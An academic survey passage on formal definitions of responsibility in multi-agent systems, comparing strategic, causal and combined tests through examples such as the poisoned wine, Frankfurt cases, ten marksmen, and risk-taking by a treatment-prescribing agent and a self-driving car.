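### The poisoned wine

Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply their definition to the case of the four community leaders whose pills killed the king. In this case, 4 grams of poison or antidote was lethal unless the other cancelled it. Leader N had 1 gram of poison and E had 3 grams, while W had 3 grams of antidote and S had 5 grams. N and E had access to the wine first, then W and S.

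A coalition is responsible for the king's death if three conditions hold:

- The history, which is the sequence of states that actually occurred, ends in a state where the king is dead.
- In some state along the history, the coalition had a uniform strategy that would have kept him alive whatever the other leaders did.
- The coalition is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it had such a strategy.

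The strategies in this definition depend only on what an agent can tell about the current state, with no separate memory of earlier ones.

No leader had such a strategy alone, but four coalitions did:

| Coalition | What its members could have done | Why the king would have survived |
|---|---|---|
| NS | both hold back | E's 3 grams of poison and W's 3 grams of antidote are not lethal, alone or together |
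| ES | both hold back | N's 1 gram of poison and W's 3 grams of antidote are not lethal, alone or together |
| WS | W drops the pill, S holds back | 3 grams of antidote are not lethal, and they leave at most 1 gram of poison |
| NEW | E drops the pill, N and W hold back | 3 grams of poison are not lethal, and S's 5 grams of antidote would leave only 2 uncancelled |

Every other coalition of three or four leaders contains NS, ES or WS, so it is not minimal.

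NW is not on the list. If N and W hold back and E drops the poison, the king survives whatever S does, but E might hold back too, and then S's 5 grams of antidote would kill him. Yazdanpanah and colleagues attribute this to N and W not knowing what E and S have done or will do. But N and W also lack control, so being able to see into the cup would not have been enough. If E has held back and S drops the antidote, the king dies even if N has added 1 gram of poison, because 4 grams of antidote remain and W can only add more.

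S belongs to three of the four coalitions and each of the others belongs to two, which matters when one divides responsibility into individual shares. In the case of the traveller with two enemies, the only responsible coalition is the pair, because neither enemy alone could have guaranteed the traveller's survival.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also express their definition in alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for what coalitions can achieve over time. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩□¬φ means that the coalition Γ has a strategy to keep φ false from now on. Given a history that ends in state q, Γ is responsible for φ if:

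- φ is true in q, and
- in some state on the history, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩□¬φ is true but ⟨⟨Γ′⟩⟩□¬φ is false for every smaller part Γ′ of Γ.

To check this, a program can go through the states on the history, test whether Γ had the power to prevent φ, and repeat the test with each member removed in turn. Removing one member at a time is enough, because a smaller coalition never has more power than a larger one. The problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. It is therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.

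### The order of moves

In the wine example, the leaders have different powers because they carry different pills. Agents with the same choices can also have different powers because they act at different times. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2024) shows this with the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court had sentenced to 100 years in prison. In 2014, Beach's lawyer petitioned for clemency. For Beach to go free, a board had to recommend clemency and then the Governor had to grant it.

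We can find out who could have guaranteed Beach's release by drawing the procedure as a tree and working backwards from the possible endings. For the Governor, we first mark the ending in which Beach goes free. We then mark any point where the Governor decides and at least one option leads to a marked point. We mark a point where the Board decides only if every option leads to a marked point, because the Governor cannot control the Board's choice. The point where the Governor decides is therefore marked, but the starting point is not, because the Board may refuse.

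An agent is responsible for Beach's imprisonment in this sense if Beach stays in prison and events actually passed through a point marked for that agent. Shi also considers the opposite order, in which the Governor acts first, and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* covers the case in which both decide at the same time.

| Order | How Beach stays in prison | Who could have guaranteed his release |
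|---|---|---|
| Board first | the Board refuses | nobody |
| Board first | the Board agrees, the Governor refuses | the Governor |
| Governor first | the Governor refuses | nobody |
| Governor first | the Governor agrees, the Board refuses | the Board |
| both at once | one or both refuse | nobody |

If the Board favours release and the Governor opposes it, the Governor had the power to free Beach only if the Board acted first. An official who wants to refuse without being responsible in this sense should therefore try to go first. If Beach goes free, both parties are responsible whatever the order, because either could have prevented the release by refusing.

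The example also shows that Yazdanpanah and colleagues treat minimal coalitions inconsistently. Suppose the Board agrees and the Governor then refuses. At the start, the two could have guaranteed Beach's release only by acting together, but once the Board had agreed, the Governor could guarantee it alone. The definition in words requires a coalition to be minimal over the whole history, so only the Governor is responsible. The logical formula checks minimality in each state separately, so the Board and the Governor are also responsible as a pair.

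Every player in Shi's games can see all earlier moves, which makes responsibility much easier to compute. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the game tree times the length of the formula that describes the outcome.

### Making it happen and letting it happen

When the Board acts first and refuses, nobody could have guaranteed Beach's release, but the Board's refusal still kept him in prison. This is active responsibility, which Lorini, Longin and Mayor distinguished from passive responsibility in 2014. Philosophers of action describe it as "seeing to it that" something happens.

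This idea is hard to define when agents act one after another. Shi considers two existing definitions. Under the first, agents see to an outcome if they follow a plan that guarantees it. But if the Board refuses at once, nobody can observe what the Governor planned to do, and Shi objects that judging the Governor by the plan alone would amount to punishing a thought. Under the second, an agent sees to an outcome by removing the last chance of any other. Suppose a doctor leaves a patient in mortal danger untreated for six days, then gives a treatment that is certain to work. The doctor has removed the last chance of death, but hardly deserves credit for ensuring the recovery, because the patient could have died on any of those six days.

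Shi's own definition has two requirements. The agent must remove the last chance of any other outcome, and must have been able to guarantee the actual outcome from the start without ever losing that ability. The doctor lost that ability by leaving the patient untreated. The Board meets both requirements if it acts first and refuses. If the Board agrees and the Governor refuses, the Governor meets them, since the Governor could have kept Beach in prison all along.

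An agent can use such definitions to choose between plans before it acts. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, study anticipation, in which an agent works out whether a plan might make it responsible for an outcome. Attribution assigns responsibility after the event. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, extend this work from fixed plans to strategies, which can respond to what happens along the way. LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces) is a language for describing finite sequences of events, with operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always".

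Their model has one agent, an environment, and a description of what the environment might do. The agent has active responsibility for an outcome if its strategy leads to that outcome whatever the environment does, and some other strategy might have avoided it. The second condition ensures that nobody is responsible for something inevitable, such as the sunrise.

Passive responsibility comes in a weak and a strong form. An agent anticipates weak passive responsibility if, for some behaviour of the environment, its strategy leads to the outcome and a different strategy would have avoided it. This is close to prevention with others fixed, with the environment in place of the other agents. For strong passive responsibility, the different strategy must also dominate the agent's own, which means that it avoids the outcome in every case where the agent's own strategy does. An agent with only weak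 responsibility can plead that it did not know what the environment would do, but this does not excuse an agent with strong responsibility, because the other strategy was at least as good in every case and better in at least one. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo et al., 2024), an earlier version of the work, calls the strong form "inexcusable".

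An agent that looks after a plant illustrates the definitions. Rain might also water the plant. If the agent waters the plant in the morning, it has active responsibility for the plant getting water at least once. If rain is certain, the agent has no active responsibility, because the plant will get water whatever the agent does. If the agent never waters the plant, it anticipates strong passive responsibility for the plant going dry, because watering would have been better in dry weather and no worse in wet weather.

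Suppose instead that the plant should get water exactly once. An agent that never waters the plant succeeds if it rains once, and one that waters it once succeeds if the weather stays dry. Neither strategy dominates the other, so an agent that never waters the plant anticipates only weak responsibility for a bad result. An agent that waters it both day and night anticipates strong responsibility, because it is bound to fail and never watering would have worked in some weather.

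De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent avoids strong passive responsibility exactly when it uses a best-effort strategy, meaning one that no other strategy strictly dominates. Such a strategy always exists. To avoid weak passive responsibility, the agent needs a strategy that dominates all the others, and often there is none. They therefore consider the strong form more useful for designing agents, since a designer can always require an agent to avoid it. But dominance ignores probabilities. Even in a desert where it almost never rains, never watering the plant would be a best-effort way to get it watered exactly once. Judging that choice requires an account of responsibility for taking risks.

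The time and memory needed to check responsibility depend on which part of the input grows. As the formula for the outcome grows, checking active or weak passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking strong passive responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. It is harder because determining whether a strategy is best-effort involves solving a game whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. All three checks are 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the environment's description but take only polynomial time in the size of the agent's strategy.

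The recorded history shows what the environment did, but not what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute weak passive responsibility to an agent if at least one possible behaviour of the environment fits that history and another strategy would have avoided the outcome under that same behaviour. Strong passive responsibility also requires that the other strategy dominate the one the agent used.

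However, the theorem they use to compute the strong form doesn't match their definition. Suppose the plant should get water exactly once, the agent never waters it, and no rain falls. The definition compares strategies across all the weather that was possible beforehand, so the agent keeps its excuse, because never watering would have worked if it had rained once. The theorem compares strategies only across behaviour that fits the record. Never watering fails in all of these cases and watering once succeeds in some, so the agent loses its excuse. The weak and strong forms always coincide under this comparison, because the agent's own strategy leads to the outcome in every case that fits the record. The definition seems closer to what people mean by an excuse, since the agent had to choose before it knew the weather. The result that attributing strong responsibility is also 2EXPTIME-complete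 relies on the theorem, so it may not apply to the definition as stated.

### Frankfurt's cases

Fischer (2012) traces Frankfurt's counterexamples back to John Locke, who imagined a man who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked. The man could not have left, but he still chose to stay.

*Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* retells Frankfurt's version. Black wants Jones to perform an action but would rather not intervene. He waits until Jones is about to decide, ready to make Jones do it if Jones is going to choose anything else. In many later versions, Black uses a device that monitors Jones's brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt points out that the circumstances that left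 Jones without an alternative did nothing to bring about his choice.

Beckers discusses a version with a harmful outcome, in which Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Black had a backup plan in case Jones decided against the poison, which was to hand him a gun and make him shoot Smith instead, and Black's plans never fail. Jones therefore had no strategy that would have saved Smith, so he is not responsible under any definition that requires guaranteed prevention. If Black counts as an agent, Jones and Black are responsible as a pair because they could have saved Smith together, but this treats Black, who did nothing, the same as Jones, who poisoned someone. If Black is part of the environment, no coalition is responsible for the death. Defining responsibility as prevention with others fixed does not make Jones responsible either, because Black's strategy includes stepping in if Jones refrains.

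Yazdanpanah and colleagues say that their account handles Frankfurt's scenario well, but they describe a different case, in which a person under the influence of medication shoots someone and could not have avoided it. Most people would agree that this person is not responsible, because the medication produced the shooting. Frankfurt's example is difficult because Black never intervenes.

One response is to use a causal definition. According to Beckers, causal models handle the structure of such cases without any problem. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, for instance, we can hold Black's intervention fixed at its actual value, "no", and suppose that Jones did not poison Smith. Smith then survives, so the poisoning caused the death. Beckers adds that Braham and van Hees are wrong to claim that their own account can handle this example.

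Another response is to judge Jones by what he could have known. In the framework of De Giacomo and colleagues, the description of the environment represents what the agent knows about it. Jones does not know about Black, so a description that reflects his knowledge includes the possibility that nobody will intervene. That possibility is consistent with what happened, and under it Smith would have lived if Jones had refrained. Jones is therefore passively responsible, and in the strong form if refraining looked at least as safe for Smith in every case he could foresee. But this approach also holds people responsible when they had no real power to prevent the outcome. Suppose someone watches a swimmer drown without trying to open a nearby cupboard that holds a lifebuoy. If the cupboard was locked and they did not know it, they are passively responsible for the death, although they could not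 have reached the lifebuoy.

Defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities reply that Jones did have an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Black's device has to detect some sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have shown that sign, even though Black would then have taken over. In the poisoning case, however, showing it would not have saved Smith. The alternative matters only if we change the outcome from "Smith dies" to something like "Jones kills Smith of his own accord". Jones could have prevented that outcome, because Black can make him shoot but cannot make him do so of his own accord. Under a strategic definition, Jones is then responsible for killing Smith of his own accord, but still not for Smith's death.

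Another reply, the dilemma defence, concerns how Black can know what Jones will decide. If the early sign does not settle the decision, Jones can still decide otherwise after showing it, and so has a real alternative. If the sign does settle the decision, the example assumes that prior events determine what Jones does. Cohen explains in *Fischer’s Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument* that some people who accept the principle think nobody is responsible for a choice that earlier events determined, and the example assumes without argument that they are wrong. Fischer therefore uses a deterministic example to argue only that, if determinism does rule out responsibility, the reason is not that it removes alternatives. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) instead offers a new example designed to avoid objections by David Widerker and Robert Kane.

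Philosophers who agree about determinism can disagree about Frankfurt's cases. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism, the view that freedom and responsibility are compatible with determinism, but rejects Frankfurt's argument for it. The paper holds that the case of Jones and Black gives no reason to stop believing that responsibility requires an alternative.

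None of this matters much if one only wants to know whom to trust with a task. Jones cannot keep Smith alive while Black is watching, so someone else should protect Smith.

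## How the causal and the strategic test differ and combine

Jones caused Smith's death but could not have prevented it. Conversely, a bystander who could have stopped a crime may have contributed nothing to it. Definitions that combine a causal and a strategic component have to specify whether Jones and the bystander are each responsible. The papers are hard to compare because their labels conflict.

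Baier and colleagues call a coalition "causally" responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by using a different strategy while everyone else kept to theirs. Karimian and colleagues call almost the same condition "passive strategic" responsibility and contrast it with causal responsibility. Both conditions are weaker than being able to guarantee prevention, and they differ from actual contribution, which requires that the agent's conduct was part of what produced the outcome.

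The three tests can each give a different answer about the same event. In an example from Baier and colleagues, eleven people vote by secret ballot and B beats A by 7 votes to 4. The outcome is A's defeat.

| Test | Who meets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| actual contribution, as Karimian and colleagues define it | each of B's seven voters | each belongs to a set of six votes that was enough for B to win |
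| prevention with others fixed | any two of B's seven voters together | if those two had switched, A would have won 6–5 |
| guaranteed prevention | any six of the eleven voters together | six votes for A guarantee that A wins, however the others vote |

Under guaranteed prevention, even the people who voted for A belong to responsible coalitions, because the four of them and any two others could have made sure that A won. The test depends on what people had the power to do, regardless of how they used it.

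### Baier, Funke and Majumdar's definitions

Baier and colleagues represent events as a game tree. At each branching point, either a player chooses an action or chance decides. At each ending, the outcome either has occurred or has not. Players use uniform strategies and never forget what they have seen or done.

A coalition acts as a single player with all its members' information. Suppose two people secretly pick heads or tails, and their picks differ. Neither could have guaranteed a match alone, but as a coalition they could have, because each would have known the other's pick.

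The paper defines three kinds of responsibility:

- **Forward responsibility.** From the start, the coalition has a strategy that avoids the outcome whatever the other players and chance do.
- **Strategic backward responsibility.** The outcome occurred, and at some point along the way the coalition had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever the others and chance did. The strategy must work from every point that the coalition could not tell apart from the actual one.
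- **Causal backward responsibility.** The outcome occurred, and a different strategy for the coalition would have avoided it, given the strategies that the others followed and the way chance turned out.

In each case the coalition must also be minimal.

An execution with three guards illustrates the definitions. The prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a second gun, which is already loaded. Guard 3 sees what the others do before deciding whether to shoot. In fact, guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner.

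Beforehand, guard 3 and either of the other guards could together have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so each of those two pairs has forward responsibility. In hindsight, only guard 3 has strategic responsibility, because guard 2 had already held fire when guard 3 had to choose, and the prisoner's life then depended on guard 3 alone.

Causal responsibility depends on what guard 3 would have done in other circumstances. If guard 3 would have fired in any case, only guard 3 is responsible. But perhaps guard 3 is of lower rank, wanted to impress the others by finishing the job, and would not have fired if guard 1 had left the gun unloaded. Then guard 1 could also have saved the prisoner, and guards 1 and 3 are each individually responsible. The guards' visible acts are the same in both versions, so an investigator could not determine from a complete record of them whether guard 1 is responsible.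 If guard 3 were a program, the investigator could run it again with a different input, but for a person they would have to rely on testimony or guesswork.

Baier and colleagues prove that every coalition with strategic responsibility contains a coalition with causal responsibility. This holds because a strategy that works against everything the others might do also works against what they actually did.

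The other result connects responsibility before and after the event. A coalition has forward responsibility exactly when, for every course of events that ends in the outcome, it contains a strategically responsible coalition, and no smaller part of it meets this condition. One direction is easy, because a strategy that works from the start covers every course of events. For the other direction, each course of events that ends in the outcome has an earliest point at which the coalition could have guaranteed avoiding it. Because the coalition never forgets anything, its strategies from these points never conflict, and it can combine them into a single plan from the start. This would fail if its members did not share their information, because one member might not know which strategy to follow.

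A computer can check any of the three conditions for a given coalition in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Baier and colleagues present this as an advantage over Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause, which is harder to check. However, the tree itself can be very large. If twenty agents each choose once between two options, it has more than a million endings, while the equations for the same situation might fit on a page.

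### Why holding the others fixed is a but-for test

Causal backward responsibility sounds like the but-for test, and Baier and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent. They start from a structural causal model and turn it into a game:

1. Each variable inside the model becomes a player, who moves after all the variables on which it depends.
2. A player's possible actions are the variable's possible values, and the player sees all earlier moves.
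3. The context gives each player a strategy, which is to choose whatever value the variable's equation prescribes after the earlier moves. If everyone follows these strategies, the game reproduces what actually happened.

If a set of players could have avoided the outcome by using a different strategy while the others kept theirs, the set passes the but-for test. In the causal model, we can force these players' variables to take the values they would have chosen under the different strategy. The other players' strategies are the equations for the remaining variables, so those variables take the same values as they would in the game. The outcome therefore does not occur in the model either.

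Conversely, if forcing new values on some variables prevents the outcome in the model, the corresponding players can prevent it in the game with the strategy of always choosing those values. Since this works for every set of variables, the minimal sets are also the same in the model and the game.

In this theorem, a but-for cause is a minimal set of variables such that changing their values could have prevented the outcome, without holding any other variables fixed. A but-for cause with one variable is always an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, but a larger one may not be. For example, when Suzy and Billy both throw, their two throws together are a but-for cause but not an actual cause, because Suzy's throw is an actual cause by itself and the pair is therefore not minimal.

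The proof also treats every variable as a player, including "Billy's rock hits", although Baier and colleagues object to using such variables to decide who is responsible. Applying the theorem to responsibility therefore requires considering only sets of variables that stand for agents' choices.

### Ten marksmen

The case of the ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, with one live bullet among them, shows how much the choice of test matters. Baier and colleagues model it as a game in which chance first decides who gets the live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows who has it. They then decide simultaneously whether to fire. Suppose the one with the live bullet fires and the prisoner dies.

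Nine marksmen could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival by holding fire, because the tenth might have had the live bullet. Only all ten together could have guaranteed it, so they are strategically responsible as a group. The causal test keeps fixed which marksman actually had the live bullet. That marksman could have saved the prisoner by not firing, whatever the other nine did, and so is the only one causally responsible.

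The group of ten contains the marksman with the live bullet, which fits the result that every strategically responsible coalition contains a causally responsible one. The result does not carry over to individuals, since the other nine belong to the strategically responsible group but have no causal responsibility. Guaranteed prevention is the harder condition for a coalition to meet, and here it makes more people responsible because it requires a larger coalition.

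Which answer is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know who killed the prisoner will prefer the causal answer. But all ten marksmen were in the same position when they had to decide, so someone who wants to judge their decisions has no reason to single out the one who happened to get the live bullet.

### The traveller with two enemies

One of the traveller's enemies poisoned the water in the canteen, the other emptied it, and the traveller died of thirst. The enemies also differed in what they knew. Assume the second enemy would have emptied the canteen whether or not it contained poison.

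| Test | Poisoner alone | Emptier alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| actual cause (Halpern's 2015 definition) | no | yes | no, because the emptier's act is a cause by itself |
| prevention with others fixed | no | no | yes |
| guaranteed prevention | no | no | yes |

The emptier could not have saved the traveller, because the water was poisoned, and the poisoner could not have helped by holding back, because the canteen would still have been empty. Both strategic tests therefore give the same result for both enemies, while the causal test distinguishes them by how the traveller actually died.

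The result for the poisoner changes if the second enemy acts conditionally. Suppose the second enemy wanted credit for the death and emptied the canteen only because they saw that someone else had poisoned it. Without the poison, the traveller would have had clean water. Given the second enemy's strategy, the poisoner could therefore have prevented the death by leaving the water alone, and is individually responsible with others fixed, even though nobody drank the poison.

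### From a causal model to a game of agents

Kerkhove and colleagues also turn a causal model into a game, but they distinguish the variables that agents control from those that belong to the environment, and only agents make moves. Each agent acts after the agents whose choices its equation depends on, and agents at the same level act simultaneously. In the car, the driver and the detector act together, and then the assistant acts. Each action works like an intervention on the agent's variable, while the environment's variables continue to follow their equations.

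An agent "follows the model" if it does what its equation prescribes, given what the earlier agents did. Kerkhove and colleagues then relate causes to strategies in three results:

- A coalition's acts are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the coalition has a strategy that avoids the outcome while all the other agents follow the model.
- For an actual cause that depends on freezing some variables, the same equivalence holds in a different game, which one builds from a model where those variables are already frozen.
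- If all the frozen variables belong to agents, one can use the original game. The agents whose acts are the cause and the agents whose acts are frozen then have a joint strategy that avoids the outcome.

All three statements need more conditions than the paper gives them. The proofs do not show that the cause is minimal. For example, when the detector has failed, the detector and the driver together could have prevented the crash, but their combined acts are not a cause, because each act is a cause by itself. The coalition must therefore be minimal, as Baier and colleagues require.

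The result about agents' frozen acts also fails in one direction. In the simple model where Suzy and Billy both throw and either throw breaks the bottle, they have a joint strategy that saves it, which is for neither to throw. The stated equivalence would then make Suzy's throw a cause with Billy's throw frozen. But if Billy's throw is frozen, the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does. The equivalence has to require that the agents with frozen acts do what they actually did.

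Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. One can use the results for actual causes that are not but-for causes only if one already knows which variables to freeze, so one cannot use the game to discover these causes. Each game also represents only one context, so an investigator who is unsure about the context would need several games.

The need for a second game matters for responsibility because an actual cause that is not a but-for cause can correspond to a power that the agent never had. Emptying the canteen caused the traveller's death because we can freeze "the traveller drinks poison", a variable that belongs to the environment, at its actual value, "no". In a game where the traveller cannot drink poison, the emptier could have saved the traveller by leaving the canteen alone, but the emptier had no such power in the game that represents the real situation.

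### The car when the detector fails

When there is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted, a working detector's signal and the assistant's braking are each but-for causes of the car not crashing. If the detector has failed, the car crashes, and all three agents' acts are but-for causes of the crash. Kerkhove and colleagues' first result therefore implies that each agent could have prevented the crash while the others followed the model.

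To test whether an agent could guarantee prevention, we have to consider everything the other agents could do, including acts that their equations would never prescribe. Three agents with two options each give eight combinations of acts. With an obstacle ahead, the car crashes in the two combinations where the driver and the assistant both keep driving, one with a signal from the detector and one without. Either the driver or the assistant can rule out both by braking. The detector can rule out only one of them, by choosing whether to signal.

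| Agent | But-for cause | Prevention with others fixed | Guaranteed prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| detector | yes | yes | no |
| assistant | yes | yes | yes |
| driver | yes | yes | yes |

Guaranteed prevention is a poor test for an engineer looking for the part to repair, because it leaves out the one component that failed. It is more useful to someone designing the car, who may want at least one safeguard that works even if everything else goes wrong.

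The assistant could have prevented the crash, though saying so may seem unfair because it had no way of knowing about the obstacle. Requiring a uniform strategy does not change this result, since braking whenever there is no signal is a uniform strategy and would have avoided the crash. That strategy would also make the car useless, but none of these tests accounts for the drawbacks of prevention. An agent can therefore count as able to prevent an outcome by doing something that nobody would want it to do.

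The verdicts also depend on what counts as an option. In *Dynamics of Causal Dependencies in Multi-agent Settings*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues let agents replace their own equations instead of just choosing an act. Their definition of strategic responsibility requires that the group be minimal and have a uniform strategy that guarantees prevention.

In one of their examples, agent i chooses 0 or 1, agent j copies i, and the outcome is that the two choices match. If j can only replace its equation with a fixed number, it cannot be sure of avoiding a match, because it does not know what i will choose, so only i and j together are responsible. But if j can replace "copy i" with "do the opposite of i", it can avoid a match whatever i does, and j alone is responsible. An agent that cannot change its program can only fix its choice at a number, but people who can rewrite the program can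 change how the agent responds to i.

### Joining contribution and prevention

Karimian and colleagues define causal responsibility separately from prevention and then require both. In their model, time passes in ticks, and at each tick all agents move at once. They look for causes by working backwards:

1. Find the tick that made the outcome true for good.
2. Replace moves in that tick with "wait", which has no effect, for as long as the remaining moves are enough to bring about the outcome. What remains is a minimal set of moves.
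3. Find the earlier tick that made those moves possible or effective, reduce it in the same way, and continue back towards the start.

The result is a causal chain, and one outcome can have several. In the paper's version of the rock throwers, breaking the bottle takes two of Suzy's small stones or one of Billy's. Suzy throws once, and later she and Billy throw simultaneously and the bottle breaks. One chain consists of Suzy picking up her stones and throwing twice, and the other of Billy picking up his stone and throwing it. If Suzy's second stone had broken the bottle before Billy threw, his throw would not belong to any chain.

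A coalition is causally responsible if every member contributed a move other than "wait" to the same chain. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while the other agents' actions stayed fixed. It has combined responsibility if it is both causally and passively responsible.

The paper's main example is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink. At the next time step, a waiter serves it. If the waiter had not served it, the second killer would have done so one step later. A guard could intervene but does nothing. The outcome occurs when someone serves the fully poisoned drink and the guard does not intervene.

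| Coalition | Causal responsibility | Passive responsibility | Combined responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| the waiter | yes | no | no |
| the guard | no | yes | no |

The killers poisoned the drink and the waiter served it. These actions form a causal chain, so the killers and the waiter are causally responsible. The guard did nothing that contributed to the crime. With the others' strategies fixed, the killers could have prevented it by not poisoning the drink, and the guard could have prevented it by intervening. The waiter could not have prevented it, because the second killer was ready to take over.

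This example also proves that neither condition implies the other, because the waiter is causally but not passively responsible, and the reverse is true of the guard. Requiring both conditions is therefore stricter than requiring either one alone.

Guaranteed prevention and active responsibility would not have identified the killers as clearly. For example, the killers have no active responsibility for the outcome because they did not make it unavoidable, as the guard could still have stopped them.

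The table lists the killers as a pair, but each of them also meets both conditions alone, because the drink would not have been lethal if either dose had been missing. Larger coalitions can meet both conditions too. The killers and the waiter all contributed to the same chain and together could have prevented the crime, so the three of them have combined responsibility as a group, even though the waiter alone does not. Karimian and colleagues note that their passive condition does not require a minimal coalition and recommend concentrating on minimal ones. With that restriction, only the two killers remain, each individually responsible.

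### Testing the conjunction

The definition seems right to hold the killers responsible and clear the waiter, but it clears the waiter for the wrong reason. Karimian and colleagues describe the waiter as an innocent bystander who lacks "strategic intent". Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, likewise describes the combined notion as taking account of both strategic intent and causal contribution. But the definition doesn't refer to anyone's intentions.

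If the second killer had not planned to serve the drink, the waiter could have prevented the crime by leaving the drink on the counter, and would have combined responsibility. The waiter's actions, knowledge and motives are the same as before. Only the second killer's plan has changed, and the waiter may have known nothing about it.

Now suppose the waiter knows about the poison, wants the victim dead and serves the drink with pleasure. The waiter still has no combined responsibility as long as the second killer is ready to step in. This is Frankfurt's case again, with the waiter as Jones and the second killer as Black. The model comes closer to this version than to the innocent one, because all agents in it can observe the current state and everyone's past moves, so the waiter can see that the drink is poisoned before serving it.

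Karimian and colleagues say that future work should add agents' knowledge, goals and intentions. A knowledge condition would be a better way to excuse an innocent waiter, because the excuse would depend on what the waiter knew. But holding a guilty waiter responsible would also require weakening the passive condition, because adding a requirement to a conjunction can only excuse more people.

Requiring both tests can also leave nobody responsible. When Suzy and Billy break the bottle simultaneously, each is causally responsible, but neither could have saved it alone. Together they could have saved it, but no chain contains moves by both of them, so the pair is not causally responsible. The same happens with two assassins whose simultaneous shots are each enough to kill.

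If we require both Halpern's definition of cause and prevention with others fixed, nobody is responsible for the traveller's death, similarly to the case above. The emptier caused the death but could not have prevented it alone. The pair could have prevented it, but the poisoner did not help to cause it. Either condition alone would make someone responsible. This seems a serious fault, because adding a second murderer should not leave nobody responsible for the murder.

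The guard has no combined responsibility because Karimian and colleagues do not count doing nothing as a cause. This would be true even if the guard were on duty and had been hired to watch for poison. Under Halpern's definition, the guard would meet both conditions. The crime would not have happened if the guard had intervened, so the guard's inaction is a but-for cause and therefore an actual cause.

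More generally, adding Halpern's definition to the passive condition would not change which individuals are responsible. An individual who could have prevented the outcome with the others' strategies fixed is a but-for cause, by Baier and colleagues' theorem, and every individual but-for cause is an actual cause. Karimian and colleagues' causal component excludes the guard only because it excludes omissions.

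Counting omissions as causes would make the negligent guard responsible, but also any customer who could have knocked the glass over. Excluding omissions would make neither responsible. The guard and the customer made the same contribution and had the same power to prevent the crime, so a definition that treats them differently must depend on which of them was supposed to act.

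## Where norms enter a definition of responsibility

In the poisoned drink case, a duty to act distinguishes the guard from the customer. Such a norm can enter a definition of responsibility in four places. It can determine which outcome is at issue, which alternatives an agent should have taken, which contributing act counts as the cause, or who had to do what. The same norm can make different agents responsible depending on where it enters.

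### Norms that pick out the outcome

Tests of causing and preventing work for any outcome that a model can describe, whether it mentions no norm ("the girl dies") or is possible only because there is a law ("the grandfather breaks the law"). In Naumov and Tao's example of the shooting in California, the grandfather was actively responsible for breaking the law but only passively responsible for the death.

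Under a norm, a danger can also count as an outcome in itself. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as reckless driving and leaving a gun where a child can reach it. These are offences even if nobody gets hurt, but most formal definitions make agents responsible only for harm that occurs.

The main example is a health-care agent that prescribes treatments. Without treatment, a patient has a 60% risk of dying. Treatments A, B and C reduce the risk to 55%, 30% and 10%.

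In earlier work, the same researchers proposed setting a limit on risk. A group is responsible if the risk exceeds the limit and the group could have kept it within the limit. With a limit of 20%, the agent is responsible if it prescribes A or B, because C would have kept the risk below 20%. The agent is responsible whether or not the patient dies, since a patient who survives treatment A faced the same risk as one who does not.

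A fixed limit works badly when every option is dangerous. If the limit is 5%, no treatment meets it, so the agent is not responsible for exceeding it, even if it chooses A over C. Gladyshev and colleagues also object that the law usually does not specify a probability at which behaviour becomes irresponsible.

### Choosing the safest option or not raising the risk

Without a fixed limit, a definition has to compare what the agent did with what it could have done. If the agent were responsible only when it could have guaranteed that the patient survived, it would never be responsible for a death, even if it chose the worst treatment, because none of the treatments is sure to work.

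The opposite problem arises with a self-driving car on a motorway. In Gladyshev and colleagues' example, the car's risk of an accident is 0.001% if it keeps its normal speed, 0.005% if it accelerates, and zero if it stops in a parking lot. A car that keeps its normal speed and has an accident is responsible for it, because stopping would have prevented it. A car that accelerates without having an accident is not responsible for anything.

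They therefore propose two definitions that compare probabilities. A group is responsible for not choosing the safest option if, for some probability r:

- the risk after the group's action is at least r
- one step earlier, the group had a joint action that every member knew would bring the risk below r, whatever the other agents did
- no smaller part of the group had such an action.

A group is responsible for raising the risk if:

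- the risk after the group's action is higher than it was one step earlier
- at that earlier step, the group had a joint action that every member knew would keep the risk from rising, whatever the other agents did
- no smaller part of the group had such an action.

| Choice | Risk before | Risk after | Responsible for not choosing the safest option | Responsible for raising the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
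| treatment A | 60% | 55% | yes | no |
| treatment B | 60% | 30% | yes | no |
| treatment C | 60% | 10% | no | no |
| car keeps its speed | 0.001% | 0.001% | yes | no |
| car accelerates | 0.001% | 0.005% | yes | yes |
| car stops | 0.001% | 0 | no | no |

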